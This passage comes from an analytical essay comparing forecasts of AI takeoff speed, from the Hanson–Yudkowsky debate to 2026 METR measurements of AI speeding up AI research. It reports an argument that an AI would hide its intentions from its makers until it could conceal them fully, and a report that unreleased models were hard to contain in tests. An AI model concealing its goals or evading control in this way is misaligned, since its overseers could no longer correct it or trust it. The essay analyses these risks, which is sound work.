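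The definition makes forecasts easier to check, but it measures economic output rather than what AI can do. If regulators keep capable machines out of most industries for ten years, a gradual improvement in AI could look like a sudden jump in the economic figures. The definition also no longer covers whether one project gets ahead of the others, which had been Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

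### The argument of 2021

The two sides debated directly in September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then discussed it with him. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they disagree mainly about what happens before anyone has a superintelligence. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful and to visibly speed up research and the economy before it could take over. Yudkowsky thought economic growth would most likely stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

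Christiano based his estimate of takeoff speed on the point at which AI will contribute as much to AI research as people do. He reasoned that if AI's contribution had been growing smoothly, it would still be growing at roughly the same rate when it passed theirs. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He asked why AI should overtake people only once its abilities were doubling every ten seconds.

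Christiano still expected an explosion eventually. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. If those intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year. He and Yudkowsky both expected feedback to produce very rapid progress eventually, but they disagreed about how much warning there would be.

Christiano had also written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor behaves completely differently when the neutron multiplication factor is 1.001 instead of 0.999. That is true in the long run, but at 1.001 the reaction takes about 693 rounds of fission to double. At the same rate of growth per round, an AI would take about 58 years to double its capability if each round of improvement took a month, and less than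 twelve hours if each took a minute. An AI has to get well past the threshold, or complete its rounds very quickly, before the difference becomes dramatic.

Yudkowsky's other, stronger objection was that having 95 percent of a technology may not produce even 10 percent of its effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano's argument holds only if AI's effects, as well as its design, improve smoothly.

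Yudkowsky again used the step from chimpanzees to humans as evidence. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to do science or use technology, so a small change could bring out such abilities. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would probably find an easy gain early. This is the best new argument for gradual takeoff, and it explains why the human case could be misleading. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that designs as general as the human mind exist. It does, but whether AI researchers reach one suddenly depends on how many useful systems can be built before it.

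Yudkowsky also described how smooth progress could produce a sudden event. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its intentions has a reason to behave well, because its makers would catch it, but once it is certain it can hide all of them, it has a reason to act on them. That last improvement in concealment might take only hours. Christiano allowed for a different exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

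In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The curve is smooth throughout, so Christiano could be right about the technology and Yudkowsky right about how it would feel. Alexander also reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which is high for the leading advocate of the gradual view.

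Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year. Yudkowsky said this would be interesting but not obviously important. A similar measure became the basis of the next major model.

### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, published by Open Philanthropy, combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency into "effective compute". Ten times the computing power with algorithms ten times as efficient gives a hundred times the effective compute. Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily do 100 percent. This definition gives takeoff the clear beginning and end that Tyler had complained were missing.

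The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first, and on how fast effective compute grows. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff would take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of the work can also do some of the research, which makes the takeoff shorter.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave his probabilities, assuming that general AI arrives by 2100. In the second column, both the start and the end refer only to the tasks of AI research and development:

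| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The second column shows a slower takeoff because Davidson expected AI research to be automated before most other work. By the time AI can do a fifth of the world's tasks, it can already do more than a fifth of AI research. Changing the starting point therefore cuts the chance of a takeoff within a year from 25 to 10 percent.

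Davidson's estimate for a takeoff of hours to weeks must be below 10 percent. It isn't comparable with Hanson's 1 percent, which also required a single AI to take over without warning, because Davidson's model describes how capable AI becomes but not who owns it. According to Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts clearly superhuman AI within a year after the takeoff ends. Alexander reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this.

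### The number that carries the dispute

In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, asked whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, without additional computers. This is Yudkowsky's case of prompt reinvestment. The answer depends mainly on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

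When AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the model has the same structure as Shulman's 2008 equation for brain emulations. The exponent he left unspecified is *r*, and progress speeds up only if *r* is above one. Here is how long a thousandfold improvement would take if the first doubling took three months:

| *r* | Time for each new doubling | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
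|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | about 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | about 19 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | about 10 months |

A thousandfold improvement takes only about four times as long with an *r* of 0.8 as with an *r* of 1.2, even though the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold. The exact position of the threshold therefore matters less for an improvement of that size than Yudkowsky's reactor analogy suggests. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because halving it halves every figure in the last column.

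In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* of about 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their range for *r* includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion, so these estimates are still informed guesses, but they rest on a quantity that people can try to measure, which the 2008 debate never had.

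*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, both from 2026, keep this structure. But a high *r* doesn't make a takeoff local. If several companies have similar AIs, they can all speed up together, as Hanson expected.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that nobody has justified the long period of accelerating growth that an intelligence explosion needs. His best cautionary example from history is a 1960 model in which the human population became infinite in 2026. The model fit past data well, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

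Thorstad also cites evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. He takes this as a reason to expect self-improvement to slow down. In terms of *r*, however, the same figures seem to favour an explosion. Companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* roughly five, well above one, even though research became much harder.

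This doesn't refute Thorstad, because a chip with twice the transistors isn't necessarily twice as good at research. He notes that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If research ability behaves like this, large gains in efficiency would produce little extra research. The chess example is ambiguous, though, because linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. On the standard scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much in their games, and a player rated 800 points above scores about a hundred times as much. Chalmers's problem of measurement therefore arises here too, and only a direct measure of research ability could settle the question.

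Thorstad is also right that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If a tenth of AI research couldn't be sped up, a takeoff over a weekend might be impossible, but ten years of progress could still happen in one year.

Thorstad criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with one example, the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Even if the example is correct, it shows high returns only at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. This objection is convincing, and it applies to any argument that projects today's *r* through many more doublings. He directs it at claims that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration, so his paper counts against Bostrom and Yudkowsky much more than against Hanson.

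### Byrnes's return to the basement

Most of these models extrapolate from methods that researchers already use. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in his essay "Foom & Doom" that this is a mistake. He expects today's language models to give way to a different kind of AI, built around a fairly simple learning method like the one he thinks the human brain uses. He wrote that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of further work.

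Byrnes keeps Yudkowsky's idea that a small group in a basement could succeed through a single insight, but his scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement. The new method would be much better than the old one, and the group could find it while the rest of the industry was working on something else. A measured *r* for language models would be weak evidence about this scenario, because it describes returns within the method he expects people to abandon.

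The human brain is good evidence that a better learning method is possible, but weaker evidence that a small group will find it all at once, since a partly working version might be useful enough to attract attention and money. Large companies also employ many people to look for new methods and could quickly copy a successful one.

Byrnes's small estimate of the remaining work makes this last problem worse. A team of sixty could do thirty person-years of work in six months. But a rival that learned the method after two months and put 180 people on it would finish first, at four months, if the work divided evenly.

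## How the 2008 predictions compare with AI since

Nobody can test Byrnes's scenario, or any other account of a takeoff, until one happens. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many predictions in passing about what AI would look like before a takeoff, and there is now evidence for or against most of them.

### The review of 2023

The most careful attempt to score the two men's predictions is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023. The reviewer used only the ebook of the debate, to avoid picking out striking hits and misses from two long careers. The ebook also covers the Jane Street debate and Yudkowsky's essay on returns to reinvested thinking, so the predictions date from 2008 to 2013. The reviewer kept the predictions that had strong evidence for or against them by 2023 and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

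| Question | Better prediction, according to the reviewer | Dissent in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | – |
| Would emulations or designed AI come first? | Yudkowsky, by a little | – |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson | Two commenters chose Yudkowsky |
| Do improvements carry over between projects? | Hanson | – |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Some thought algorithms deserved more credit |
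| Does accumulated human knowledge matter much? | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | One commenter chose Hanson outright |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Depends on the reading, leaning to Hanson | One commenter saw very few insights behind recent models |
| Do simple designs work across many fields? | No clear prediction by Yudkowsky | One commenter saw an "obvious advantage" for Yudkowsky |

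The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did "a little better", and thought one could argue for anything from a draw to a clear win for him. The margin is small because the two questions about sharing are nearly the same, and if they count as one, the five easier cases split evenly.

Scores like these depend on people agreeing about how the predictions turned out. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* remarked that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time". Scoring also penalises people who make many claims. A critic of Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* replied that thinkers without a mixed record mostly have no record, because they never made any big claims. Garfinkel later narrowed his complaint about takeoff speed to a judgement on the reasoning, which does not depend on how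 things turn out. He held that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s because the arguments still had large gaps.

### Emulations, and who builds AI

Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first, and Yudkowsky expected designed AI. Yudkowsky was right, since nobody has emulated a human brain and designed AI already does part of the work of AI researchers. The reviewer gave him only a little credit for this because both men had said they were very unsure about dates. Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the rapid progress of machine learning had probably made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

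Much of Hanson's economics applies to designed AI as well as brain emulations, because it requires only workers that their owners can copy. His expectation that machines would become good enough at a huge number of jobs all at once holds up less well. Today's AI systems do not share people's strengths and weaknesses as emulations would, so they may take over work more unevenly.

Hanson did much better at predicting who would build powerful AI. The Singularity Institute had hoped to be the small team that succeeded. In 2006 it asked for money on its website to create a self-improving AI, and at Jane Street Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". But the leading systems have come from very large companies that sell access to them. One of these, Anthropic, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November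 2026, according to the Associated Press. A small group might still find a much better method, as Byrnes expects.

### Computing power and insight

Size has been a great advantage largely because computing power has mattered so much. Histories of the current era usually begin in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. Its main techniques were old, and the reviewer argues that the important step was running it on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network within a week. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

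One commenter on the review gave figures for this. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while the computation used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold. Together these make nearly 19 doublings, about 13 of them from more computation. Another commenter thought even the factor of 44 overstated the progress in algorithms, because it tracks a single task. They compared it to measuring all progress in software by how much successive programs could compress one picture. A third cited estimates for computer vision in which algorithms and hardware contributed about equally. Even an equal split counts against Yudkowsky, who expected algorithms to dominate.

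A better defence of Yudkowsky is a thought experiment from the same discussion. Suppose someone could send back to 2008 either a stock of modern AI chips or the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The commenter thought researchers would get further with the paper. Even if that is true, researchers might not have been able to write the paper without the chips. Much of what they know about good designs comes from trying them at scale, and cheap computing made those trials affordable.

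Yudkowsky says AI has needed so much computation because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". With this explanation, he keeps his claim about what is possible but gives up his claim about what people would actually do, which mattered more in a debate about what AI projects would look like.

Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop computer from 1996 could support a mind about as formidable as a human one also remains unsettled. Nobody has come close to building one. According to the reviewer, even the frugal start-up Keen Technologies needed equipment that would easily have been the most powerful supercomputer of 2008. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky should get credit whenever a small model matches an older one ten times its size with a tenth of the training computation. Such gains show that the computation required keeps falling,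 but a few tenfold reductions are little evidence of how low it can go. Only a much better theory of how minds work, or an AI that designs a mind for an old desktop, could settle the guess.

### Knowledge, and how machines get it

Hardly anyone disputes that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Modern AI systems don't need its hand-entered facts. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might contain too little, or have the wrong content or format. He had also expected AI that could use Cyc's contents to be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. Language models, which learn by predicting text, reversed that order.

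Knowledge still mattered after Cyc failed. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and the reviewer points out that Google's paper on PaLM 2 lists more people for work on the data than on the architecture. Hanson was therefore right that a capable AI would need a vast amount of human content, but wrong about how it would get it. Yudkowsky was right that a machine could learn from a large pool of electronic text, though he expected a good design to need much less of it.

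Game-playing programs gave Yudkowsky better evidence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky wrote that the knowledge Go experts had accumulated over centuries was worthless to the program, although on his reading of Hanson it should have protected people against rapid gains. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. The reviewer added that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II did start from records of human play, and that this game has hidden information and far more complicated rules.

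Since the review, the evidence has shifted slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favour those that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this has driven recent gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Like AlphaGo Zero, a model that learns from its own checked attempts depends less on human examples. But it usually starts as a language model that already contains much human knowledge, and the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

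### What AI projects can share

The reviewer called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs could share what they had learned. Developers can connect a language model to a network trained on images, or reuse one network's internal descriptions of text or pictures for new tasks. They can also merge two related image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Two commenters thought this point favored Yudkowsky. One thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge directly. The other thought Hanson's view made it very surprising that developers mostly discard the old network and train the next one from scratch. A third commenter replied by citing research in which averaging had worked for language models too. But it worked only for models that shared a starting point and the early part of their training, and rival companies' models usually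 don't.

Specifying what is being shared resolves most of this dispute. Yudkowsky was largely right that nobody can take a concept out of one network and install it in an unrelated one. But a rival can catch up without doing that. It can train its own model on another model's answers, as hobbyists did with the output of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or it can copy a published method. An improvement to the transformer may help with speech, text and images, because most developers have converged on similar designs, as Hanson predicted. Whether one project can pull away depends more on these ways of catching up than on exchanging parts of a network.

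Rivals can learn only from what they can see, and companies now hide a good deal. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information would speed up competitors, improvements carry over between projects, as Hanson argued. But Anthropic's secrecy also brings it closer to UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself.

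### Simple designs and small insights

Yudkowsky has said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many narrow fields. GPT-3, released in 2020, was a single large network that could do a wide range of text tasks. Yudkowsky recalled arguing in 2008 that people can design cars without having a special brain region for it. The reviewer searched the ebook for this argument and did not find it. Yudkowsky did say there that a human-level AI would have to work across many fields, but this does not imply that the AI would be simple.

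The part of the recollection about Hanson is easier to confirm. He had a low opinion of raw data and clever architecture, and a reader who agreed with him would have found GPT-3 very surprising.

Hanson better predicted how the work gets done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the product of a hundred small improvements over GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's account of ordinary technology. A commenter objected that the main difference was far more computation, and expected a simple program to match GPT-4 within two or three years, once engineers had removed the first version's clumsy workarounds. Both descriptions can be true, since thousands of people add small improvements and the resulting design can still be short enough to describe in a few pages.

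### What the two men have said since

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had supported his views more than Hanson's. By then he had long given up his institute's plan to build a self-improving AI, and he later called for international law to ban very large clusters of AI chips. The reviewer took the proposal as a sign that he had changed his mind about computing power, since a ban on clusters would push researchers towards better algorithms. But he may have proposed it only because inspectors can find large clusters more easily than new algorithms. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

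People disagree about what Hanson now believes. The reviewer put Hanson's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent. One commenter recalled Hanson giving about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, while another thought his real figure was close to 100 percent over a longer period. That last figure is based on Hanson's expectation that artificial descendants will eventually replace people, which he does not regard as a disaster. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about what would count as a bad outcome than about whether humans will stay in charge.

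### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole record, which began in 2019. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows between three- and fourfold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second.

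Such a trend is easy to misjudge even at close range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from early 2026, recalls a forecast, made when the record was about five hours, that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster soon decided this was much too cautious. In November, METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, but it was measured on a new and harder set of tasks, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

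METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people.

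A longer time horizon on tasks with checkable answers also doesn't show a general gain in ability. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hanson thought a newly built AI would lack the wisdom for work such as choosing what to investigate next, which is the part of research where AI still looks weakest.

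### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2008 nobody could observe the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described. METR has now come fairly close to observing it. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

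Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

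Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Few people had expected such a large change so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

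Double the original pace is still much slower than a hard takeoff. Fitting a year of the old progress into one week would take 52 times the original pace, or nearly five more doublings. The single doubling so far, which took about a year, is consistent with later ones taking just as long or with each taking half as long as the one before. Progress would reach 52 times the original pace in 2031 in the first case and in about a year in the second.

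Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looked for a way to choose between them by dividing the loop into three steps:

1. **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** Labour alone has already doubled the pace, which rules out the view that computing power holds everything back from the start. A shortage of computing for experiments could still begin to matter later.
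3. **More effort produces better AI.** This looks slightly stronger than before, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, though he wrote that it "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that the world could handle that. Hanson's old argument about bottlenecks now bears on whether progress would keep accelerating after automation. The milder version of his argument is still untested, though the extreme version has failed its first test.

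### Leads, secrets and unreleased models

Public models from the leading companies have stayed close in capability. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was roughly four months. Eight days later the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newest model had about matched that score. Hanson expected this pattern from an industry with shared methods and many competitors.

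METR's figures contain a possible exception. They show progress speeding up 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times across all developers. If that difference were real and lasted, Anthropic would gain on the average each year by half a year of progress at the old rate. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

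Public models may also be a poor guide to who is ahead. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they had released, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Mowshowitz says that outsiders who see only released models can easily miss the acceleration. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who says the companies also run their models on vastly more computing power than any customer does.

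These reports give some support to both sides of the 2008 argument. A company that uses its best AI internally to build the next one is following UberTool's plan, and rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. Yet two companies reportedly reached this position at the same time, and the news got out. The leaks Hanson expected have so far revealed that the models exist but not how to build them, which would be much more useful to a competitor.

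### What only a takeoff could decide

One commenter on the 2023 review advised postponing most of the scoring because "we're not yet in the end of days". The reviewer had also described the scored predictions as incidental. Evidence about Cyc, emulations and company size shows whether Hanson or Yudkowsky better understood the path to powerful AI, but it is only indirect evidence about what happens once people are no longer needed to improve AI.

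Yudkowsky's 2008 concession can be checked sooner. It concerned an AI that progresses smoothly past the level of a very smart human with no insight into its own workings. Part of this has happened, since models already outdo skilled people at many checkable tasks and got there through years of fairly steady improvement by large teams. But AI now does a substantial part of the research that improves it, so it no longer clearly lacks that insight. Yudkowsky can argue that this feedback loop is only now forming, and Hanson can point out that it is forming at several companies at once.

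No current measurement can answer two of the questions from 2008. One is whether an AI project could do without chip makers, power companies and other suppliers, as Yudkowsky expected of an AI with advanced nanotechnology. The leading AI companies still depend completely on such suppliers. The other is how much advantage a lead of a few months would give if progress became ten or fifty times faster, since rivals have so far copied one another only at human speed.

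Forecasters looking at the same evidence still differ widely. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could appear. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer he quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In a debate on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If people still direct most of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027, Todd's extrapolation will have failed and Erdil's slower forecast will look better.
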